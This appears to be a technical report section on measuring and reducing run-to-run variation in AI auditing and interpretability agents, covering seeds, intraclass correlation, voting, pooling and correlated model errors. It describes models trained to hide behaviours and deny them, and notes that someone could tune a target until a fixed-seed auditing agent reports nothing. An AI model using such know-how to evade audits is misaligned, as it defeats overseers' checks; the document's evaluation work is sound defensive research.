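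If the model is no longer available, an auditor can still read the recorded run and repeat its experiments on the target. An auditor who has the agent's weights could also check whether the stated model, with the stated seed, would have written the recorded report. This check could use the technique from *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, which compares runs by feeding the model a fixed text token by token and comparing the scores at each step.

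### What exact repetition is good for

Auditors benefit the most, since they can confirm that a report came from the tool and settings its owner claims. Debugging is also easier, because an engineer who finds a false report can repeat the run, stop it at the round where the reasoning went wrong, and inspect the information the agent had at that point.

In regression testing, exact repetition lets an engineer detect the effect of a change without statistics. In the earlier example of a 50-case regression set, two runs of the same agent disagreed on about nine cases by chance. If the agent repeats exactly, they should disagree on none, so a single difference after a supposedly harmless software update shows that the update had an effect, though not whether the agent got better or worse. A deliberate change to the prompt will alter most of the output texts, so the engineer still has to compare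 success rates over many runs to evaluate it.

Exact repetition also doesn't make findings more likely to be correct. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of being right on each of 100 cases when it samples freely. With a pinned seed, it will give the same answers on every run, right on about 70 cases and wrong on the rest. The seed determines which cases it gets right, and a user with a new case can't tell whether it is one of them.

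Pinning the seed also removes a warning. Without a pinned seed, exactly one of two runs on the same case would be correct with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, and the disagreement would often alert the user. With the seed pinned, the second run repeats any mistake word for word, and a user who takes the repetition as confirmation is worse off than without the pinned seed.

The developer should choose the seed before seeing any results. In this example, the number of correct findings would vary between seeds by chance alone, with a standard deviation of about 4.6, so the best of 20 seeds would typically get about 79 cases right. A developer who reported only that seed would appear to have a better agent, but the agent's success rate on new cases would fall back to about 70%.

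A seed also doesn't protect against small changes in the input. If a user writes "locate" instead of "find", the model calculates different scores, and the same random numbers can then lead to different tokens. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, the changed date led to different tokens even with greedy decoding.

### The case against deterministic inference

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (January 2026) argued that exact repetition does harm, because a language model defines a probability distribution over possible answers and forcing it to give a single answer hides what an evaluator needs to know. Suppose an agent finds a target's hidden behaviour in 45% of sampled runs. Greedy decoding might miss it every time, or find it every time, and either result would mislead an evaluator who ran the agent once.

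The argument matters most for rare failures. Joshi and colleagues report that dangerous outputs, such as replies that break a model's safety rules, appeared only when they sampled many answers and varied the prompts. They found that models which seemed perfectly reliable on standard prompts often failed when the wording changed. They also warn that determinism makes exploits dependable, because an attacker's prompt that works once will keep working.

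They accept that identical output is valuable for debugging, regression testing and some scientific audits. But as a general goal, they prefer what they call distributional reproducibility, where each kind of answer keeps the same frequency across seeds, hardware and server load. They also want semantic stability, where the wording may change but the meaning and the task's outcome do not.

Much of this is an objection to testing only once, which repeatable runs don't require. An evaluator can test a deterministic agent with 500 different seeds and see the same spread of answers as with free sampling, because SGLang's seeded mode changes only where the random numbers come from. The evaluator can also reproduce any rare failure and study it. The failures under changed wording aren't a reason to avoid determinism either, since an evaluator can test a deterministic agent with any number of wordings.

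A developer could therefore test over many seeds and deploy with one. The measured success rate would still apply to new cases of the same kind, provided the developer did not choose the seed based on its results. The rate would describe the agent's performance across cases, and rerunning a single case would add no information because the fixed seed would give the same result.

The warning about exploits is more serious if the deployed seed never changes. Someone who trains a target model and has a copy of the agent could keep adjusting the target until the agent, run with that seed, reports no problems. The developer can make this harder by drawing a new seed for each case after the target model is final, and storing the seed with the recording. An auditor could still repeat the run exactly, but nobody could test the target against that seed in advance.

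## Measuring how much the findings vary

Testing an agent with many seeds produces a spread of findings. To state an error rate, a developer has to know how wide this spread is and what causes it. Some of the spread comes from random sampling, and the rest from choices people make before a run starts, such as the wording of the instructions, the tools in the scaffold, the texts the agent examines and the model that writes the explanations.

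To separate these causes, the developer runs one configuration several times on the same case, with a new seed each time. They then change a single element, such as the wording of the instructions, and repeat the runs with each version. If the effects are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add, as the within-laboratory and between-laboratory variances do in ISO 5725.

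Suppose an agent's accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points when only the seed changes, and 13 points when the wording changes too. The wording then contributes √(13² − 5²), or 12 points, and holding the seed constant would remove only about 15% of the variance. The same subtraction works for the other elements. But changing one element at a time can miss combinations, such as a prompt that causes problems only with a particular scaffold.

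### Five runs on the same case

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) gives a clear example of variation between runs. Its targets were small models that recommend for or against buying a car according to a hidden rule. The agent saw ten of the target's decisions, with scores for how much each detail of the car had influenced them, and GPT-5.1 wrote down the rule it inferred. GPT-4.1 then applied this rule to 90 other cars, and accuracy is the share of the target's decisions that it predicted correctly.

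One target recommended a car if it dated from 2010 or earlier. All five runs found this rule and scored 1.00. Another target used a tree of conditions on fuel economy, interior and horsepower, and the five runs gave these results:

| Run | Rule the agent reported for recommending a car | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cloth interior and at most $80,000, or leather and $25,000 to $55,000 | 0.76 |
| 2 | Cloth and under $80,000, or leather, under $60,000 and under 30 miles per gallon | 0.87 |
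| 3 | An odd number of these: cloth interior, used condition, front-wheel drive | 0.47 |
| 4 | 18 to 27 or 40 to 45 miles per gallon | 0.57 |
| 5 | Cloth and under $80,000, or leather and $25,000 to $60,000 | 0.77 |

The mean accuracy is 0.69. To get the standard deviation, the developer squares each run's distance from the mean, adds up the squares, divides by the number of runs minus one, and takes the square root. The result is 0.16. Five runs give only a rough estimate. If the results are normally distributed, as is usually assumed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.47.

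Wang and colleagues drop the highest and lowest of the five scores and average the other three, which gives a trimmed mean of 0.70. This suits their comparison of interpretability methods, because one odd run can't distort it. They point out that trimming reduces the problem without removing it. An engineer who runs the agent once gets one of the five rules in the table, not the trimmed mean.

The reports on the simple rule meet correctness-based determinism, as far as five runs can show. Their wording differed, and two added that all other details were irrelevant, but every version gives the same answer for every car. An agent that got the rule wrong in 20% of runs would still get it right five times in a row about a third of the time, so the developer would need more runs or a check on each report to be sure. The reports on the harder rule fail because even one wrong report is enough to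 fail, and none of the five recovered the full rule.

Runs 1, 2 and 5 also roughly agree. According to all three, the decision depends on the interior and the price, but the target's rule doesn't use price. A user who happened to get these three reports would have good reason to be confident in a false explanation, especially since it predicts most of the target's decisions.

### Averages that hide changing verdicts

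When a test covers many cases, changes between runs can cancel out in the overall score. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) examined tools that search for malicious add-ons for AI agents, running each three times with the same settings. The standard deviation of the tools' overall scores was mostly below 0.02. But the verdicts of two tools changed between runs for 57% and 64% of the add-ons in one dataset.

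*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, reports two figures that show how results vary between runs. The first is the share of tasks the agent completed in at least one of three runs, and the second is the share it completed in all three.

Suppose an interpretability agent is run three times on the same 100 cases and is right on about 70 of them each time. If they are always the same 70 cases, the agent is right at least once on 70% of cases and right in all three runs on 70%. If each case instead has an independent 70% chance in each run, the agent will be right at least once on about 97% of cases and in all three runs on only about 34%. A single report on a new case is right 70% of the time either way, but the remedies differ. If the agent always fails on the same 30 cases, the developer should find out what they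 have in common and exclude such cases from the agent's permitted inputs. If the failures vary between runs, running the agent again can help.

### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) expresses this difference as a number. It is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from real differences between cases:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance between the cases' long-run average scores, and σ_w² is the variance between runs on the same case. The ICC is 1 if runs on the same case always agree and 0 if all cases have the same long-run average. With only a few runs per case, the observed averages also vary by chance, so the developer has to subtract σ_w²/T from the variance of those averages to estimate σ_b², where T is the number of runs per case.

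Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend reporting the ICC alongside accuracy. They compare two agents that are both right 73% of the time but have ICCs of 0.66 and 0.30. If each finding is simply right or wrong and the average accuracy is μ, the ICC also determines how often two runs on the same case disagree:

P(disagree) = 2μ(1 − μ)(1 − ICC)

Two runs of the more consistent agent would disagree on about 13% of cases, and two runs of the other on about 28%.

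Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents based on older models up to 64 times per question. On the hardest questions in one set, an agent using GPT-4o was right 6.6% of the time, with an ICC of 0.30, while one using GPT-5 was right 44% of the time, with an ICC of 0.63. ICC estimates stabilized after 8 to 16 runs per question on structured tasks, but complex reasoning needed at least 32. By that standard, the five runs in the car example can reveal a problem but are too few to measure it.

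More runs per case are a poor way to measure average accuracy, however. With n cases and T runs on each, the variance of the measured average is

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

Testing more cases reduces the error in the average result from both variation between cases and variation between runs, but running each case more times reduces only the error from variation between runs. If the variance between cases is five times the variance between runs, 400 runs spread over 100 cases give a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs spread over 10 cases. A developer who needs to estimate both the average result and how much results vary between runs could run the agent a few times on every case and many times on a random subset.

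### How often newer agents agree with themselves

Newer models still vary between runs. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) gave four research agents simulated monthly returns on an asset and eight series that might help to predict them. Each agent could write and run code, and had to conclude whether its forecast would beat the historical average. Liu could then compare that conclusion with the known truth. An agent searching for hidden behaviour has a similar job, because it also investigates, may find nothing, and then gives a verdict.

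Liu ran each agent three times on 40 of the datasets, half with no usable signal and half with a weak one.

| Agent | All three runs agreed, no signal | All three runs agreed, weak signal | Chance that two runs disagree | Share of variance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 85% | 12% | 26% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85% | 70% | 15% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 70% | 70% | 20% | 46% |
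| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 15% | not given | not given |

Since the ICC is the share of variance that does not come from repeated runs, the figures in the last column correspond to ICCs of about 0.74, 0.59 and 0.54. These estimates are rough because each condition had only 20 datasets. The agents' results could also be consistent across runs and still be wrong. In a larger set of 110 datasets with no signal, the agents reported that they could beat the average for 16% to 44% of them, compared with 8% for a conventional statistical test.

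The ICC can mislead when used alone, because it depends on the mix of cases. For the two car rules, with five runs on each, the ICC is about 0.78. An ICC of 0.75 or higher is conventionally considered good, but the agent never fully recovered the harder rule, and its accuracy on that rule ranged from 0.47 to 0.87. The ICC is high only because one case was very easy and the other was hard. Two cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, but any test set that mixes trivial and difficult cases will raise the ICC in the same way.

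An excellent agent can also have a poor ICC. If an agent is right 99% of the time on every case, the cases don't differ in difficulty, so its ICC is zero, even though two runs disagree on only 2% of cases. Mustahsan and colleagues suggest trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC also improves, but this rule would count against replacing their 73%-accurate agent with the 99% one. It is more useful to an engineer to know how often runs disagree on easy cases and how often on hard ones.

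### Changing the data, the explaining model or the wording

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed one element of an interpretability method at a time. They studied explanations of the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. This is an auxiliary network that splits a model's activations into thousands of separate features, each of which responds to certain kinds of text. A language model reads texts that activate a feature strongly and describes what they have in common. Another language model then helps to score the description, using one of four scores:

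- Simulation: how well predictions made from the description match the feature's actual activations.
- Detection: how well the scoring model can tell texts that activate the feature from texts that don't.
- Fuzzing: how well it can judge whether marked words within a text are ones that activate the feature.
- Purity: whether the texts that activate the feature most strongly all express the described concept.

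The researchers used two target models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features in each experiment. They tried four collections of text, two explaining models (Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini), and three rewordings of each description. They also drew the example texts five times, each time picking ten at random from the 100 that most activated the feature. Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The table gives the ICC for Pythia and then for Apertus.

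| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example texts drawn | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Explaining model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

An estimated share of variance can fall below zero, even though the true share can't, when the features' average scores differ less than expected by chance. Redrawing the example texts therefore removed almost all the differences between features in the simulation and purity scores. A developer who tested this method with a single draw would not know whether a high score reflected a well-explained feature or a lucky set of texts.

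Rewording the description had much less effect, except on fuzzing. This is reassuring about the scoring, but it doesn't show that an agent would work as well with reworded instructions, because the researchers reworded the finished description, not the prompt that produced it. Gemini Flash wrote the rewordings that it later scored. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them for Pythia instead, the ICC for purity fell from 0.65 to 0.46, while the ICC for detection rose slightly.

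Averages can conceal this instability. With Apertus, the average detection score stayed between 0.599 and 0.604 over the five draws, but the ten top-scoring features overlapped between draws no more than random lists would. Researchers often pick the best-explained features for closer study, and here a new draw would have given them a different list. Not all averages were this stable. On Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 between draws.

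For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly identical descriptions, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Comparing the descriptions would not have revealed this variation. Most of it must come from the scoring step and the texts it used, not from the finding. A developer can check for this by scoring one finished report several times on different texts before attributing the spread to the agent.

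van der Ben and colleagues also wanted to know whether such scores can show that one design of sparse autoencoder is better than another. Of the variance they divided between the design and the four choices above, the design accounted for 15% in one case and 3% or less in the other seven. The estimates are approximate, since the researchers did not test every combination, but a published difference between two designs could easily come from the choice of texts.

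### Changing the instructions

Liu tested the wording of the instructions by having agents analyse the same 160 datasets under three versions of the task. Liu added a sentence to one version saying that earlier research pointed to a real signal, added a sentence to another saying that forecasting was very unlikely to work, and added nothing to the third. GPT-6.1 Terra concluded that it could beat the average in 34% of cases with the sceptical sentence, 68% with no added sentence and 87% with the optimistic one. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 32%, 46% and 61%. Terra had exploited a flaw in some of the simulated data, but the gap between its optimistic and sceptical results was still 42 percentage points when Liu counted every affected run against the effect.

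An engineer could easily mention in an interpretability agent's instructions that an earlier audit found nothing, simply to save the agent some work. If the agent reacts as Terra did, it will be more likely to report finding nothing, and the safety case will count the earlier audit's conclusion twice.

Liu also tested a sentence instructing the agents to report success only if they would reject chance as an explanation at the 5% level, allowing for every model they had tried. On datasets with no signal, Opus's false-positive rate fell from 34% to 3%, Sol's from 20% to zero and Terra's from 41% to 1%. But the agents also detected fewer real signals, with detection rates falling from 74% to 45% for Opus, from 59% to 6% for Sol and from 71% to 15% for Terra. An instruction that makes an agent's reports of a signal more trustworthy can therefore make its reports of no signal nearly worthless,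 so the developer has to measure both kinds of error for each version of the prompt.

### Changing the scaffold

Before attributing a higher score to a change in the scaffold, the developer needs to know how much the score varies when nothing relevant has changed. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) reports such a measurement for a group of agents that suggest diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. The researchers removed components that run only after the system has ranked the possible diseases, so the removal could not affect the ranking. The share of 624 patients whose correct disease came first still changed by 1 to 2.5 percentage points, because each test ran the ranking again. If a score rises by 2 points with a new scaffold in a test of that size, the increase may be due to chance alone.

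The differences between scaffolds are much larger in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and not to admit to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each version 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for 11,648 runs in all. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to name up to ten possible behaviours, and the run counted as a success if another language model judged that any of them was right.

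When the agent could only chat with the target, it succeeded in about 37% of runs according to the summary that Sheshadri and colleagues published in March 2026, and 35.5% according to the paper. With the best set of tools, it succeeded in 58.0%. In that set, a helper model wrote many varied texts, which the target continued as raw text outside the usual chat format. When the agent had to write these texts itself, the same technique did no better than ordinary chat. With two similar tools that used a helper model, the agent succeeded in 53.2% and 51.6% of runs. Another tool, which modified the target's activations to make it more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

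New tools can also change which behaviours an agent finds. When the agent could read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program, its overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. But it identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, and a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. A developer who saw only the overall rates might treat the agent with and without the transcripts as nearly interchangeable, and lose the ability to detect a behaviour that the safety case depends on.

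Even the success rate for a single behaviour can hide differences between target models. The 64 runs cover four target models, with 16 runs on each. Success in 17 runs could mean that the agent has about a one in four chance on every model, or that it nearly always succeeds on one model and nearly always fails on the other three. The developer needs the results for each model to tell which is the case.

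Testing the tools separately doesn't predict how well the agent will do with them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which produced good evidence on their own often failed to help the agent. The agent might use a good tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation, follow false leads, or see the behaviour without recognising its importance. The developer therefore has to measure how much the complete agent's findings vary between runs.

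Measuring each stage of a tool separately can help find the source of variation. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a tool that searches agents' code for endless loops. An ordinary program lists suspicious places, and a language model filters the list. In three runs, the program always listed the same 340 places, but the language model kept 74, 73 and 70 of them, which covered 68, 64 and 60 real problems. The model kept only four fewer places in the last run than in the first, but the last run caught eight fewer real problems.

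Agents that work in several steps may vary more between runs than a single prompt. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) compared ways of removing personal information from medical records. Over five trials, the standard deviation of the overall score was 0.018 for a system with two cooperating agents and 0.002 for a single prompt. The two also used different Claude models, so the extra steps may not explain the whole difference. The agents' best runs were better than any run of the single prompt, so evaluators may be tempted to report only the best.

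### Variation that belongs to the target model

Variation can come from the target model as well as from the tool. If an agent gives different explanations for different prompts, the target may work differently on them. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separated these two sources for algorithms that search for circuits. Such algorithms score every connection in the target by its effect on the output and keep the highest-scoring ones. Their results vary even though they don't use a language model to write reports.

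Wu and colleagues first tested how circuits vary when the algorithm gets a new sample of the same kind of sentences. They took four samples of 1,000 sentences from a set of about 10,000 and measured how much two circuits overlapped by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in either. The leading method changes the input gradually from one sentence to another, for example from "The books on the table" to "The book on the table", and gives each step equal weight. They instead weighted each step by how much the connection's activation changed in it. With this correction, the circuits overlapped as much as before or more, so at least part of the variation came from the tool.

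The variation between sentence patterns had a different cause. When GPT-2 Small chose between singular and plural verbs, the circuits for individual sentences fell into two groups depending on the pattern, and circuits from different groups had almost no connections in common. The model appears to solve what people consider one task in more than one way, so two reports that name different components can both be right, each for its own sentence pattern. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because nobody can test every way of phrasing it. Models trained to use fewer connections had the same problem.

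A third kind of variation came from the way researchers score circuits. The usual score, unfaithfulness, is

U = |1 − Q_circuit / Q_model|

where Q is the change in the output when the input changes from one sentence to the other. Suppose the full model's output changes by 0.80 and the circuit's by 0.60. Then U is 0.25. If the model's output changes by only 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, U is 20, although the circuit is off by 0.20 in both cases. Wu and colleagues found that extremely bad scores usually came from sentences that barely affected the full model. An engineer who saw the score jump from 0.25 to 20 might wrongly conclude that the explanation had broken down.

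The developer of an interpretability agent can use a similar method to tell whether variation comes from the agent or from the target model. If the agent gives conflicting reports on the same prompts and the same recorded answers from the target, the variation comes from the agent. If its reports conflict only when the prompts change, the developer should test each explanation on both sets of prompts. The target behaves differently on the two sets if each explanation predicts its behaviour on its own prompts but not on the others, whereas the agent was wrong if an explanation fails even on its own prompts.

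Findings can also vary with how the target was trained. In AuditBench, the agent with its best tools found the hidden behaviour in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. Those tools lost most of their advantage on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had received the stronger training. An engineer therefore couldn't use an average over these groups to predict results on a new target.

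### What to put in the tool operational requirements

These measurements show which elements the tool operational requirements have to fix and how much variation they have to declare. For an agent that recovers decision rules like those in the car example, the entries might be:

| Entry | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Instruction template | One stored text, in which users fill in only the target's name and a description of its inputs |
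| Expectations | Users may not tell the agent what they or earlier auditors expect it to find |
| Permitted targets | Models that make yes-or-no decisions, trained by the methods covered in the tests |
| Permitted inputs | The prompt patterns used in the tests, listed in full |
| Data sample | Ten decisions, drawn at random from a stated pool, with a new draw for each run |
| Scaffold | The listed tools, with a fixed limit on tokens |
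| Form of the finding | One rule, not a list of ten candidates |
| Stated spread | For each class of rule: mean accuracy, standard deviation between runs, and how often two runs disagree, with the numbers of cases and runs |

The classes matter most in the last entry. If more runs confirmed the car results, they would support a claim about rules with a single condition. For rules with three conditions, the developer would have to declare a standard deviation of about 0.16 or exclude them from the agent's permitted uses. Because the user doesn't know the target's rule in advance, the requirement has to define the class by something the user can observe, such as the kind of decision or the number of inputs, rather than by how easy the rule is. The spread must then cover every rule that a target in that class could follow.

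van der Ben and colleagues propose a similar checklist for publications, covering the text collection, the way of choosing examples, the number of draws, the explaining model and at least one measure of stability. They also suggest treating scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the top-ranked features overlap less than twice as much as chance would produce. These thresholds are for comparing methods, and passing them doesn't show that the explanations are right.

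A fixed template removes the variation caused by wording only if everyone uses it. If users need to write their own instructions, the developer has to test a range of wordings and include their effect in the stated spread. If the developer picks the template by its score, the final measurements have to use cases that weren't used to pick it, for the same reason that nobody should pick a seed by its results.

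## Combining several runs or several models

A user who sees the spread knows that another run might have ended differently, but still has to act on some finding. The obvious remedy is to run the agent several times and combine the results. A trimmed mean of accuracy scores over five runs, as in the car example, is enough for comparing methods, but an engineer has to combine the actual findings. The engineer can take a majority vote, pool every finding that any run reports, or have another language model weigh all the reports and write a final one. The choice strongly affects how often the combined tool misses a hidden behaviour and how often it raises a false alarm.

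### Majority voting

If an odd number n of independent runs are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

P(majority right) = Σ C(n,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k)

The sum runs over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If each of five runs is right 82% of the time, the chance is about 18% that exactly three are right, 41% that exactly four are, and 37% that all five are, so the vote is right about 96% of the time.

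This assumes that all cases are equally hard. An agent could also average 82% by doing very well on most cases and badly on the rest:

| Cases | Share of all cases | One run right | Vote of five right | Vote of very many runs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 95% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Hard | 20% | 30% | 16% | 0% |
| All | 100% | 82% | 83% | 80% |

The vote moves each case towards the verdict the agent gives most often. That verdict is wrong on the hard cases, so voting makes those results worse. This loss cancels nearly all the gain on the easy cases. With enough runs, the vote does worse than a single run.

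Voting does make the findings more consistent. Two single runs would disagree on 16% of these cases, but two majority votes of five runs each would disagree on only about 6%. The user would see far fewer contradictions but almost as many errors. A developer can check in advance whether voting is likely to help by running the agent several times on each test case. Voting helps if the agent is right more than half the time on nearly every case, and hurts on any case where it is usually wrong.

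Voting is also awkward when findings are written descriptions, because someone has to decide which reports mean the same thing. In the car example, a vote on the harder rule would probably have chosen the false explanation that three of the five runs shared.

### Pooling the findings

If an agent usually misses a hidden behaviour, a majority vote across runs will almost always miss it too. Pooling the findings from all runs needs only one run to succeed. If each of ten independent runs has probability p of reporting something, at least one does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10. The same formula applies to false alarms. For the table, we assume that a run reports a hidden behaviour 13% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there is none.

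| Rule | Finds the hidden behaviour | Accuses a clean model |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 13% | 5% |
| Any of ten runs | 75% | 40% |
| At least two of ten | 38% | 9% |
| At least six of ten | Less than 0.1% | Practically never |

The 9% is probably too high in practice, because false alarms from different runs will often be about different behaviours, and the developer can require two reports of the same behaviour.

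A false-alarm rate of 40% can be acceptable if each report names a specific behaviour, because an engineer can then test the target for it directly. Pooling therefore mostly adds extra testing. In return, the developer gets a more informative clean report, because ten runs would all miss the behaviour 25% of the time, compared with 87% for one run. Pooling doesn't help with any behaviour the agent is unable to detect.

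### Anthropic's auditing agents

In July 2025, a team working with Anthropic tried the remaining method, having a model weigh the reports. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Marks, trentbrick and colleagues, 2025) describes an investigator agent that could chat with a target model, search the target's training data and use interpretability tools. Researchers had trained the target to pursue a goal and keep it secret, and had earlier given teams of people the same puzzle.

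An agent running a single investigation found the goal 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so the team ran many investigations in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. According to a reading group's notes on the work (Boyer, 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*), the outer agent started from ten randomly chosen reports, each from a run lasting three to eight hours.

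A majority vote over ten such runs would have found the goal less than once in a thousand attempts, so the outer agent did more than count reports. It still fell well short of the 75% that pooling would give. Every run investigated the same target, so differences in difficulty between cases can't explain the gap. If the ten runs were independent, about three in four sets of reports contained the right answer, and the outer agent failed to settle on it in almost half of those sets. This inference is rough because it takes the number ten from the notes and uses an estimated success rate of 13% per run. But it suggests that recognising a correct report among nine wrong ones is hard in itself.

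The aggregate used about ten times as much work, and the two success rates don't show whether one much longer investigation would have done as well. They also don't show how often the outer agent would accuse a clean model. Marks and colleagues warn that the results may be unrepresentative because they developed their agents on the same target that they used for the test. The 56 AuditBench models that Anthropic has since released would allow a broader test.

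Two other agents from the same project show the limits of repetition. One wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had described, and 88% of its runs produced a test that distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. Most of its failures were on a few subtle or rare behaviours, where a vote would probably fail too. The other held hundreds of parallel conversations with a target and found seven of ten implanted behaviours, but a person had to review the many worrying transcripts it produced.

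*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a general reason to examine the runs' reasoning instead of counting their answers: a shared bias can push many runs towards the same wrong answer. A model that weighs the runs' reports can select a correct minority answer, but it can also reject one or accept a persuasive mistake. No formula predicts how often it will do either, so the developer has to measure both rates.

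### What happened when people wrote the same program separately

Runs of one agent share weights and therefore blind spots. Using different models might avoid this. Engineers had the same hope for N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of the same program and a voter compares the outputs. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely fail on the same input.

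*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million test cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

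The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 127 would be expected if their failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For instance, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true mathematically but not with limited numerical precision.

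Shared faults affected programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They also warned that the result might not extend to other programs. They took it to mean that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works.

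Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected. Many of the faulty programs drew a circle through three points where the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

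Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Part of that drop came from one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures and which two sound partners could always outvote. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting removed the unusual mistakes, but a group could still fail wherever two of its members shared a fault.

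### How many votes a panel is worth

The correlation r between voters' errors measures how far they fail on the same cases. If all pairs have the same correlation, the average of n votes varies as much as the average of a smaller number of independent votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten voters count as ten when r = 0 and as one when r = 1. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so a panel with r = 0.5 never counts as more than two independent votes. For repeated runs of one agent, r is the intraclass correlation. In the example with easy and hard cases, r is about 0.46, so five runs count as about 1.8 independent runs.

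Language models from different companies also make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different providers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

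In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models, including more recent ones, choose the better of two responses.

| Panel | Voters | Average correlation | Effective votes |
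|---|---|---|---|
| Seven model families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped. Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem either, because the judges in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different companies.

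When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. When at least one disagreed, the majority was wrong on 37% of the items. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears. Knight and Leveson mention that the Airbus A310's slat and flap control compared the outputs of two programs and disconnected if they differed too much, without trying to decide which was right. A developer could likewise withhold a finding and call in a person whenever the agents disagree.

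The effective number of votes does not predict accuracy. The panel of eleven in the table has 3.8 effective votes and was right 91.5% of the time, but the three frontier models alone, with 1.4 effective votes, were right 93.3% of the time. The small models added independent errors, but they also erred more often. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula gives the exact variance of the average error only if all the voters' errors have the same variance.

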